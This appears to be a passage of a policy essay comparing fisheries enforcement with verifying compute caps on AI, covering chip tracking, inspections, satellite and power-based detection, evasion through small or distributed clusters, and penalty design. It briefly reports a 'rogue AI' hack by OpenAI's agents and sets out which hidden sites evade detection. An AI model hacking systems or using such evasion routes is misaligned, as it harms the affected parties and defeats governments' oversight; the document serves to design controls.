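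The British Columbia rule for discrepancies that exceed the tolerance would work well for AI companies. The auditor would examine all the company's jobs for that period instead of a sample, at the company's expense, and evaluators would follow the next period's work as it happened. A full review would be a nuisance for an honest company that kept poor records, and the rule is partly meant to give such companies a reason to keep better ones. Skippers in British Columbia learned to count their fish accurately because mistakes were expensive, and most were passing the audits after the first year.

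## Tracking vessels and tracking chips

An audit can catch a skipper who keeps a false logbook, but not one who fishes without telling anybody. Fisheries authorities use tracking devices and satellites to look for such boats. Governments enforcing an AI cap would have a similar problem with undeclared chips and data centres.

### How authorities follow fishing boats

Fishing boats carry two main kinds of tracking device. A vessel monitoring system (VMS) works out the boat's position from navigation satellites and sends it to the authorities, often every hour or two. The automatic identification system (AIS) is a radio transmitter that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed to anyone in range. Engineers designed AIS to prevent collisions, but satellites can also pick up the signal, so researchers can use it to track much of the world's industrial fishing.

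Governments require fishing vessels to use a vessel monitoring system (VMS), which skippers cannot legally switch off. Competitors cannot receive its signals, and governments usually keep the data confidential. Signals from the automatic identification system (AIS) are public, but the rules on using it vary by country, region and vessel size, and switching it off is sometimes legal.

Both devices show where a boat is and how it moves. A trawler towing a net travels slowly and steadily, and a longliner goes back along the line it has set, so software can estimate from a track when a boat was fishing. The track might show that a trawler spent six hours towing in a closed area, but not whether the net held five tonnes of cod or fifty, or how much the crew threw back. For that, officials still need an observer, a camera or a count at the dock.

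### Boats that disappear from the map

Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, measured how often crews switch AIS off, using 3.7 billion messages from fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019. Many gaps in the signal have innocent causes, such as radio interference or a lack of satellites overhead. They therefore counted only gaps of at least 12 hours, more than 50 nautical miles from shore, in areas with good reception, and from vessels that had been transmitting regularly beforehand. When they tested the method on known cases, 86% of the gaps it flagged were deliberate.

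The study found 55,368 suspected cases of vessels switching off their tracking devices, which hid between 3% and 6% of fishing vessels' time in these waters. More than 40% of the vessels had done so at least once. Spanish vessels hid up to 14% of their time, American vessels up to 8% and Chinese vessels up to 5%.

Some of these crews were probably hiding illegal fishing. Many signals disappeared just outside another country's waters, or near refrigerated cargo ships that can take fish from a boat at sea and mix legal and illegal catches. The *Oyang 77* switched off its AIS nine times near Argentina's waters before the Argentine coast guard caught it fishing there illegally. But tuna boats also went silent near pirates, and American trawlers did so off Alaska, probably to keep rivals away from good fishing grounds. American officials could still follow those trawlers by VMS. Argentine and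 West African officials probably could not track the foreign fleets near their waters this way, because other governments held the VMS data.

AI companies also want to hide their work from competitors, so a confidential system like VMS would suit them better than a public one. But under an international cap, confidential reports to each company's own government would leave every other government in Argentina's position. An international body would have to receive the reports, or the governments would have to share them.

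Welch and colleagues' method looks for gaps in AIS broadcasts, so it cannot find a boat that has never carried AIS. Satellite radar can detect such boats, even at night or through cloud, because metal hulls strongly reflect its pulses. Software compares the vessels in each radar image with the AIS positions recorded at that moment, and any vessel without a match was not broadcasting.

In January 2024, researchers led by Fernando Paolo and David Kroodsma published the first global map made this way, using five years of radar and optical images of coastal waters. Global Fishing Watch's *Study reveals 75 percent of the world's industrial fishing vessels are hidden* reports that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking. The map showed seven vessels in Asia for every one in Europe, whereas the public data had suggested that the two continents had similar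 amounts of fishing.

Many of the boats in the 75% had no legal duty to broadcast, and some may have been reporting to their own governments by VMS, so the figure is not an estimate of illegal fishing. It does show how misleading a map can be when it includes only boats whose operators choose to broadcast.

### Why a second sensor helps so much

Radar can detect a boat even if its crew has turned off AIS. Comparing the two also gives an estimate of how many boats both missed. Suppose 30 boats in an area are broadcasting, and radar detects 100 boats, of which 25 match a broadcast. Radar has found 25 of the 30 broadcasting boats, or five-sixths. If it is equally good at finding silent boats, the 75 it found are five-sixths of all the silent boats. There are then about 90 silent boats, including 15 that both systems missed, and 120 boats altogether. In general, if A boats broadcast, radar finds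 R, and M appear in both sets, the estimated total is A × R / M.

This estimate is too low if the silent boats are smaller, because radar often misses small boats. The share of fishing done by silent boats also varies greatly by region. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, attributed about 35% of longline activity north of Madagascar to vessels that were not broadcasting, but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

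A second sensor can also show that vessels are largely obeying a ban. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (Raynor, Orofino and colleagues, 2025) found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres in reserves that ban industrial fishing, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters. AIS alone could not have distinguished empty reserves from reserves full of boats that weren't broadcasting.

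*Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025), published the same day, found industrial fishing in 47% of the world's coastal protected areas, and 67% of the vessels detected were untracked. Despite the apparent conflict, this study and Raynor and colleagues' can both be right if a few boats enter many reserves. Seguin and colleagues counted an area if vessels fished there at any time in three years, while Raynor and colleagues measured how many vessels were present at one moment. Seguin and colleagues also included areas that allow some fishing.

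### Where the chips are

An AI regulator could use close equivalents of most of these tools.

| Method | Fisheries counterpart | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Vessel register | Who owns a chip and where it should be | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for old ones |
| Location report from the chip | VMS | Roughly where the chip is | Feasible soon, but needs better protection against tampering |
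| Inspection of a data centre | Boarding a vessel | Whether the declared chips are there | Feasible now, if inspectors have access |
| Satellite images | Satellite radar | That a large data centre exists | Works now above about 10 megawatts |
| Electricity records | None in common use | That a site draws a lot of steady power | Works now, but only as a rough guide |

A register is easiest to keep for new chips because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and that only three companies make the fast memory those processors need. A regulator could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre.

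Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced so far. Epoch AI could name the owner of 15.7 million, or 78%, but its catalogue of data centres accounted for only 15%. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government could do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

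A register also goes out of date as chips change hands. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and any of them could divert it. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner that all such estimates are uncertain because investigators know only about the smuggling they have detected.

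Feldgoise and his colleagues compared ways to check where exported chips are. They looked at in-person, mail and video inspections, companies' inventory software, and several electronic methods of locating chips. Only in-person inspections and ping-based location verification met all their standards for accuracy, security and reliability.

In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of that server. If someone had moved it to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow reply does not prove that the chip has moved, because a busy network can also cause delays.

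The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pinging did. They still see serious limitations in pinging and would send inspectors to follow up suspicious results. Pinging also depends on the digital key that identifies each chip staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought chips probably needed better protection against tampering before governments could rely on such reports.

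A chip that stops replying gives the regulator reason to investigate, as does a boat that stops broadcasting its position over AIS. But chips also go silent because they break, lose their connection or sit in storage. If 1% of a million chips went silent for these reasons each month, the regulator would have 10,000 cases to explain. It would do better to look for patterns, such as 2,000 chips from one building going silent on the same day.

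In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks to prevent chips from being smuggled to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025, Nvidia had already announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Foster's account is second-hand and he supports the bill, but Nvidia's tool makes his account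 more plausible.

On 18 November, negotiators were still deciding what to put in the yearly defence bill, which may include the act. The version of the act that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. It applies to chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. That scope makes sense for stopping smugglers, but an AI cap would also have to cover chips in American data centres, where the leading American companies do much of their training.

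### Inspecting data centres

Inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If a company declares 20,000 chips but has moved 2% of them elsewhere, an inspector who looks for 150 chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

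Inspections must come with too little notice for the company to bring the chips back first. Rehman mainly objects that the Chip Security Act mentions only "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice. Letting an owner choose which fishing trips carry an observer has the same weakness.

Agreements between governments can allow surprise inspections, but governments may hesitate to request them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) reports that no member has ever done so. A request amounts to a public accusation, and members of the whaling commission also avoided publicly accusing the Soviet Union. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by having a computer choose some sites at random every month, so that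 an inspection would not imply suspicion of the host.

### Looking for data centres from outside

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. To find others, a regulator could use satellite images and electricity records, which, like radar at sea, do not depend on the operator's honesty. But a data centre is harder to pick out among other buildings than a ship is on a mostly empty sea.

Larger sites are easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a building that small with large cooling equipment stands out. At a site with 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 chips fits into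 a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

In one test, software that searched satellite images recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that an operator could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which is enough to train a frontier model.

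Electricity records have a similar limit. A site with 100 chips uses about 100 kilowatts, and millions of commercial customers use roughly as much. If a search wrongly flagged 1% of two million customers, inspectors would have 20,000 false alarms to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms.

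Combining the three methods helps less than it would if they were independent, because all three are weaker against smaller sites, which have less visible cooling, use less electricity and have fewer employees who might talk. If each method had a 50% chance of finding a site, their combined chance would be below the 87.5% that independent methods would give.

Data centres are harder to hide than boats in one respect, because they cannot move. A radar satellite may pass over a boat only once before it leaves, but analysts can photograph the same building for months and watch the cooling equipment arrive. The registers would also make later searches easier, because if new chips can no longer go missing, the regulator mainly has to find those that were already hidden when the agreement began. Scher and Thiergart would rely more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centres, partly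 because such sites may be hard to detect and partly because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

### What the chips are doing

Knowing where every chip in the world is would not show whether anyone was exceeding a cap. A trawler has to travel to the fishing grounds and slow down to tow its net, so its track gives some evidence of whether it is fishing. But the same chip can be used to run a model for customers in the morning and train a new one in the afternoon without leaving its rack.

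Software can sometimes tell these uses apart by analyzing patterns in power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that such software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work. The 95% figure is therefore like a discard rate measured on fishing trips with an observer aboard, when the regulator needs the rate for trips without one.

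A meter inside the chip that counted its operations would provide better evidence. H100s already have such counters, but engineers added them to find faults, and they do not resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If chipmakers started now, the meters would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

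In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about computing in each other's data centres, but could probably do so after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency and that the rules would have to cover secret military work.

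A national regulator supervising a few companies has an easier task because it can demand their records, send in inspectors and punish anyone who lies to the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart also stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. A domestic cap could therefore start with inspections and audits of declared compute, while an agreement between the United States and China might have to wait for better equipment or allow more intrusive inspections.

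Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting what a group of chips can do. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside world. The outside connection is fast enough to send text to customers, but too slow for the chips to take part efficiently in a large training run spread over many groups. Fisheries regulators similarly restrict equipment when they set a minimum mesh size so that small fish can escape the net. An inspector can check the mesh in port without watching the boat fish. Similarly, an inspector could check a data centre's cables without reading any of the company's code. The company could still train smaller models within each group.

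### Small boats and small clusters

Tracking rules often exempt small boats. The European Union, for example, has generally required VMS on fishing vessels of at least 12 metres and AIS on those of at least 15. Each small boat catches little, and a tracking device costs its owner a larger share of income. But the FAO estimates that small-scale fisheries together take at least 40% of the world's catch, so exempting small boats can leave a large part of the total untracked.

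The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues exempts clusters with the computing power of 16 H100s or less, partly so that ordinary people will not break the rules by accident. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that would start regulating at roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. The smallest sites that satellites reliably find use about 10 megawatts, several hundred times as much as the roughly 16 kilowatts used by a cluster of 16 H100s. Below 10 megawatts, the treaty would therefore depend mainly on chip registers and informants.

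A thousand boats that each land ten tonnes take 10,000 tonnes even if they never coordinate, but a thousand small clusters can train one large model only if they work together, exchanging a great deal of data. The treaty therefore counts separate chips as one cluster if their connection is fast enough or if someone has networked them to work together.

Such networks can be hard to find even when they are banned. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines how an evader might train a large model on many clusters, each too small to need registration. It recommends also requiring registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In its simulation, which is based on published experiments, this rule nearly doubles the evader's cost and forces the evader to use five times as many sites.

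MIRI expects that a secret network of this size would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. A technician might report the network, or inspectors making a surprise visit to one site might find a link to the others. MIRI concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep the network secret.

That conclusion seems reasonable for a company but less certain for a government. Doubling the cost might not stop a state that considered the model vital to its security, and such a state could also put more pressure on technicians to keep quiet. The simulation extrapolates to training runs larger than anyone has tried this way. MIRI also assumes that governments would locate nearly all existing chips when the treaty began, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of a million untraced chips would leave considerable room for evasion. But the memory rule is cheap,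 and it makes evasion harder to conceal by requiring more people and equipment, just as a large illegal fishing fleet is harder to conceal than a single boat.

### Checking limits on research

Research on better algorithms can leave even less evidence than a small cluster. The draft treaty would restrict some of this research, because better algorithms weaken a fixed compute cap.

Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that about half of the new methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. The treaty would require registration only for clusters at least twice that size, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small. But many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so researchers often have to confirm promising ideas in larger experiments, which would be easier to detect.

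Scher lists 28 measures that could help verify a ban on certain kinds of research. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the most promising ways to find secret projects, and governments could begin using both immediately. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He favours monitoring known companies with AI tools that would check research code and alert inspectors only when they found a possible violation. These tools would need more development, and inspectors would have to make sure each company ran them on all of its code.

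Scher also proposes reviewing the methods used in large training runs. Someone might discover a better algorithm in a secret laboratory, but would probably want to use it on a large cluster, where inspectors could notice an unfamiliar method. The southern bluefin fraud came to light in a similar way, because crews could hide their catch at sea but still had to sell it in Japan. The review would fail if the developer also had a large secret data centre, which he considers the hardest problem.

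The problem grows as AI takes over more of the research. A secret project today needs chips and skilled researchers, any of whom might reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research, such a project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher points out that close monitoring of AI systems at least raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people.

Those objections are serious. VMS records where a boat goes, but some of Scher's measures would record what researchers write and whom they talk to. He warns that governments could misuse these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A cap that only slows development could avoid the most intrusive measures by leaving research legal and lowering the compute limit as algorithms improve. The regulator would then need to know how fast algorithms were improving, but not who had come up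 with each improvement.

Independent tests of new models would help with that, and could also reveal hidden work. Fisheries scientists suspect unreported fishing when a stock shrinks faster than reported catches and natural causes can explain. If a company's models improve faster than its declared compute and known methods can explain, inspectors would have a similar reason to look for an undeclared cluster or an unreported discovery. Scher cautions that researchers cannot yet predict capability well enough for such a result to prove a violation, and the tests would miss any model the company kept secret.

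## Penalties, overruns and parties outside the agreement

Finding an undeclared cluster, or a hold full of illegal cod, gives other operators a reason to comply only if the owner then loses more than the breach earned. For an operator that cares only about money, breaking a limit pays whenever

G > p × F

where G is the gain from the breach, p is the chance that the authorities both detect it and impose a penalty, and F is the penalty. If a skipper earns an extra $10,000 from an illegal haul and has one chance in ten of paying for it, a fine has to exceed $100,000 to deter him.

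### What cheating paid in New England

King and Sutinen (2010), in *Rational noncompliance and the liquidation of Northeast groundfish resources*, estimated each of these terms for the boats that catch cod, haddock and flounder off New England. They used enforcement records and a 2007 survey of fishers, managers, scientists and enforcement officials. The figures below are for a mid-sized trawler.

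| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Extra earnings per trip from fishing illegally | $5,500 |
| Chance that officials detect a violation | 32.5% |
| Chance that a detected violation leads to a penalty | 33.1% |
| Average penalty first assessed | $20,455 |
| Share of it paid after settlement | 53% |
| Expected penalty | $1,166 |

A crew that cheated therefore came out $4,334 ahead on an average trip. Better detection alone would not have changed this. If officials had detected every violation but still penalized only a third, the expected penalty would have been about $3,600. If they had instead penalized every violation they already detected, it would have been about $3,500. At the existing odds of being caught and penalized, the amount paid would have had to rise from about $10,800 to more than $51,000 to cancel the gain from cheating.

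The chance of detection is the least certain figure, because nobody can count undetected violations. Lenfest Ocean Program's *New England Fisheries Enforcement* (2009), a summary by the study's funder, reports that fishers surveyed thought officials detected 42% of violations, while enforcement staff thought the figure was 24%. If the enforcement staff were right, cheating was even more profitable than the table suggests.

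Even so, most of the catch was legal. King and Sutinen estimated that crews took 12–24% illegally, up from 6–14% in the 1980s. Many fishers obey rules because they think they should, or because their neighbours would disapprove if they didn't, but these motives were weak in New England because many fishers there considered the rules arbitrary and unfair. A fairly small group of habitual offenders took most of the illegal catch, so King and Sutinen wanted criminal penalties and the loss of all fishing rights for some violations. The Lenfest Ocean Program's summary adds that occasional offenders should face lighter penalties, because equally harsh penalties for everyone make the system look unfair and reduce voluntary compliance.

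These figures predate the region's present system of catch shares, which the fishery adopted in 2010 (CLF 2022). The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, argues in the same source that poor design of the whole system helped Carlos Rafael misreport his catch for so long. A judge eventually sentenced him to 46 months in prison, and a later settlement with the fisheries agency ended his career in commercial fishing.

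### Fines for AI developers

Suppose a developer can gain a lead worth $1 billion by exceeding its compute cap, and has a 30% chance of paying a penalty for it. The penalty must exceed $3.3 billion to deter the breach. If 30% is only the chance of detection, and a third of detected breaches lead to a penalty, as in New England's fisheries, the penalty must exceed about $10 billion.

California's SB 53, the state's main law on frontier AI, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). At a 30% chance of being penalized, the expected penalty is at most $300,000 per violation. The law penalizes a large developer for failing to publish required documents, making false statements about risk, failing to report certain incidents or breaking its own safety framework. It doesn't limit compute, so a developer could multiply its training compute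 without committing any of these violations.

The next table applies this maximum penalty and three others to an invented company with yearly revenue of $50 billion and a training run that costs $1 billion. The last column shows the largest gain from a violation that each penalty would outweigh if the company had a 30% chance of incurring it.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | For this company | Largest gain deterred |
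|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $300,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $3 million | $900,000 |
| California's SB 1047, repeat violation (vetoed) | 30% of the cost of training compute | $300 million | $90 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide revenue | $1.5 billion | $450 million |

None of the four would deter a breach worth $1 billion. The two state laws began with larger penalties. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's maximums were cut by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts the law's flat maximum with an earlier proposal to tie penalties to the cost of compute. Those penalties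 would have grown with the size of the training run.

The legislature wrote these penalties for failures of transparency, so their size is less surprising than it would be for breaches of a compute cap. But SB 53 proved too narrow even for its own subject. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Most incidents that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to toughen it.

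In early December 2026 state senator Josh Becker and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a bill that would create an actual cap. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would limit the share of compute that five leading developers may use for recursive self-improvement, and make them wait before using new models to train others. A state office would review both limits every quarter, and independent evaluators would check monthly reports. If legislators kept SB 53's maximum penalty, a developer could treat the penalty as a modest fee for exceeding the cap.

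Tying penalties to the gain can keep them in proportion. Under a European Union law on illegal fishing that took effect in 2010, member states must be able to fine an offender at least five times the value of the illegal catch, and eight times for a repeat within five years. If courts imposed those amounts, a fivefold fine would deter anyone with more than a 20% chance of paying it, and an eightfold fine anyone with more than a 12.5% chance. This approach would be harder to apply to AI because a two-month lead, unlike fish, has no market price, and lawyers could dispute its value for years.

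Fines are also limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If its leaders believe that the first developer to reach some level of capability will dominate the industry, they may expect to gain more from a breach than the whole company is worth. A young company that expects to fail without a breakthrough has even less to lose.

### Longer waits and fewer chips

A regulator could penalize a developer with an extra wait instead of a fine, which avoids having to estimate what a lead is worth in dollars. Suppose a developer breaks a waiting rule by starting its next model three months early, with a 30% chance of being caught and punished. If each month is worth about the same to the developer, an extra wait of more than ten months would deter it. The penalty also becomes more severe as competition intensifies. During the wait, the developer would have to stop both new frontier training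 and research with the model it built in breach of the rule.

The regulator could also suspend chip deliveries to an offender. If developers' compute grows fivefold a year, a company that receives no new chips for six months ends up with about 45% of the compute it would otherwise have had. This penalty needs little cooperation from the offender, because the regulator can give the order to a few suppliers. But the company keeps the chips it has, so a suspension doesn't end a breach already under way.

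Both penalties would harm customers and investors who had no part in the breach, and officials may hesitate to cripple a company whose models run hospitals or banks. Small, predictable penalties are easier to impose. The European Union introduced penalty points for fishing licences, which work like points on a driving licence. A boat that gets 18 points loses its licence for two months, and one with 90 loses it permanently. The points stay with the licence when the owner sells the boat. For AI, points would have to follow a model, its weights and the team that built it if another company bought them.

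Stopping a breach early also reduces the penalty needed to deter it. If every detected breach ends before the developer gains anything, cheating pays only when

(1 − p) × G > p × F

With a gain of $1 billion and a 30% chance of detection, the penalty must then exceed $2.3 billion instead of $3.3 billion. At a 90% chance, it must exceed only about $111 million. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working in laboratories and data centres could make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide. If so, paying for inspectors would deter large developers more cheaply than threatening fines that no court is likely to impose.

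### Repaying an overrun

One penalty particular to fisheries is deducting an overrun from the next year's quota. This works because fish stocks regrow. The textbook stock used earlier starts at 400,000 tonnes, with a catch limit of 100,000. If the fleet takes 120,000 tonnes, the stock falls to 380,000. The next year it adds 99,750 tonnes, so cutting the catch to 80,000 brings it back to 399,750, almost its original size.

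Deducting an overrun tonne for tonne from later quotas is not enough when the stock is small. At 200,000 tonnes the same stock adds 75,000 a year, and an overrun of 20,000 tonnes also reduces the next year's growth. The fleet would have to give up about 25,000 tonnes to undo the damage within a year. The European Union's 2009 control rules therefore added a multiplier that grew with the size of the overrun, up to double for a country that exceeded its quota by more than half. Spain exceeded its mackerel quota by about 19,600 tonnes in 2010 and had about 39,200 deducted from later quotas. The European Commission first spread the deductions over five years and later extended them to 2023, so they still applied to boats that had done nothing wrong in 2010 more than a decade later.

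Repayment works poorly for an AI cap because a single breach can produce a lasting model. Suppose a developer with an allowance of 30 units of compute uses 50, and the regulator deducts 20 units the following year. The developer still has the stronger model, which earns money and helps to build its successor. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, that detecting a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied is too late to serve as a warning.

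The size of the debt also becomes ambiguous as algorithms improve. If the regulator divides every allowance by ten to offset a year of progress, the developer's 30 units become 3. A debt left at 20 units would then use up the developer's whole allowance for nearly seven years, at 3 units a year. If the debt is instead converted into effective compute, it falls to 2 units, which the developer could clear within the year while keeping the model.

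Repayment is still a sensible remedy for small accidents and bookkeeping errors, such as using 30.5 units instead of 30. It gives an honest developer a reason to report the mistake promptly, especially if the law punishes concealment more harshly. For a larger breach, the developer should also have to stop using the model until evaluators have examined it.

### How much undetected cheating to tolerate

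No set of inspections can guarantee detection, so governments have to decide how much hidden activity to tolerate. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this decision in 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven.

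Suppose, for illustration, that 100 suspicious tremors occur each year and one is a secret test. If inspectors choose tremors at random, three inspections a year have a 3% chance of finding the test and seven have a 7% chance. Over ten years with one test a year, the chances of finding at least one rise to 26% and 52%. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they could still miss a secret test with either three or seven inspections.

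Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept. More inspections would have increased confidence but also created more opportunities for spying. The negotiators disagreed about other matters too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

Opponents of a full ban based their arguments on real technical doubts. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. Opponents assumed this would be easy and treated any possibility of cheating as reason enough to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard the cavity would be to build and hide. Daley expects similar disputes over how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly.

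How much a hidden site matters depends heavily on where the limit is set. A site with 1,000 H100 chips, too small for satellites to find reliably, can perform roughly 10²⁴ operations in a month at typical efficiency. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which forbids new training runs above that figure, such a site would be a serious threat. If the cap were 10²⁷ operations, the site would need about 80 years to reach it, and negotiators could reasonably ignore it at first. They could not ignore it for long, however. With algorithms improving tenfold a year, after two years the site could train a model as capable as the cap originally allowed in less than ten months.

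Daley also describes how attempts to remove doubt can make agreement harder. Inspectors who see more can learn how a country builds its best models, so its government restricts their access. The restriction leaves more uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand even more access. He suggests testing monitoring methods jointly before governments commit to positions.

Rivals have tested verification methods together before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later both countries ratified a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground tests. In an AI version, each country could hide a training run of known size on its own territory and let the other's inspectors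 look for it. Governments would still have to decide how many missed runs they could accept, but they could base that decision on a measured rate.

### How Atlantic bluefin tuna recovered

Governments ignored cheating on Atlantic bluefin tuna quotas for years, then largely brought it under control. The eastern stock spawns in the Mediterranean, and the catch is sold mainly to Japan for sushi. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets the stock's catch limits, but its members, which include the European Union, Japan and the North African states, each police their own fleets.

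From the late 1990s, crews increasingly caught tuna alive and towed them in cages to farms for fattening. Live fish were hard to weigh, and catch reports became unreliable. ICCAT's scientists estimated that fleets took about 50,000 tonnes a year between 1998 and 2006, against limits of around 30,000. In 2006 the scientists advised a catch of about 15,000 tonnes. ICCAT's members instead adopted a recovery plan that allowed 29,500 tonnes for 2007, and the fleets took an estimated 61,000 that year, about twice the limit.

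ICCAT commissioned an independent review, which three experts delivered in 2008. They called the management of the eastern bluefin tuna stock "an international disgrace" and recommended suspending the fishery until members obeyed the rules. The members kept fishing and set a limit of 22,000 tonnes for 2009, well above the scientific advice.

In October 2009, Monaco proposed banning international commercial trade in the species by listing it under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. The ban would have closed the Japanese market to most of the fleet. The following month, ICCAT cut the limit it had planned for 2010 from 19,950 tonnes to 13,500. In March 2010, CITES members rejected Monaco's proposal by 68 votes to 20, with 30 abstentions. ICCAT still reduced the limit again, to 12,900 tonnes for 2011.

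Enforcement tightened over the same years. From 2008 every consignment of bluefin needed a government-validated catch document, so that importers could trace the fish to a boat and a quota. Observers sailed on all the large purse seiners and watched transfers at the farms. The purse seine season shrank to a month, and members had to retire boats or keep them in port. Most fleets also had to release fish below 30 kg, whereas the limit before 2007 was 10 kg.

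| Year | Limit (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 29,500 | about 61,000 (scientists' estimate) |
| 2008 | 28,500 | about 24,000 (reported) |
| 2009 | 22,000 | about 20,000 (reported) |
| 2010 | 13,500 | about 11,000 (reported) |
| 2011 | 12,900 | about 10,000 (reported) |

The stock then grew faster than most scientists had expected. ICCAT raised the limit to 36,000 tonnes by 2020 and to 40,570 for 2023. In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the species from "endangered" to "least concern".

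The steps overlapped, so the evidence for each differs in strength. Reported catches had already fallen in 2008, when the limit had barely changed and nobody had yet proposed a trade ban. If the reports were accurate, the most likely explanation is the new documents, inspections and shorter seasons. But an analysis of trade data for the Pew Environment Group suggested that sales in 2010 were still more than twice the limit. Some of those fish may have spent a year or more gaining weight in cages, so the analysis doesn't prove that the fleets caught twice their quota in 2010. It is still a reason to doubt that cheating stopped so suddenly.

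The threatened trade ban best explains why the cut was so deep. Scientists had been recommending about 15,000 tonnes or less for three years, and the independent review had asked for something even stricter. The members accepted a limit in that range only after Monaco put their largest market at risk. The review may have helped by making the failure harder to deny, but it did not on its own bring the limit down to the scientific advice.

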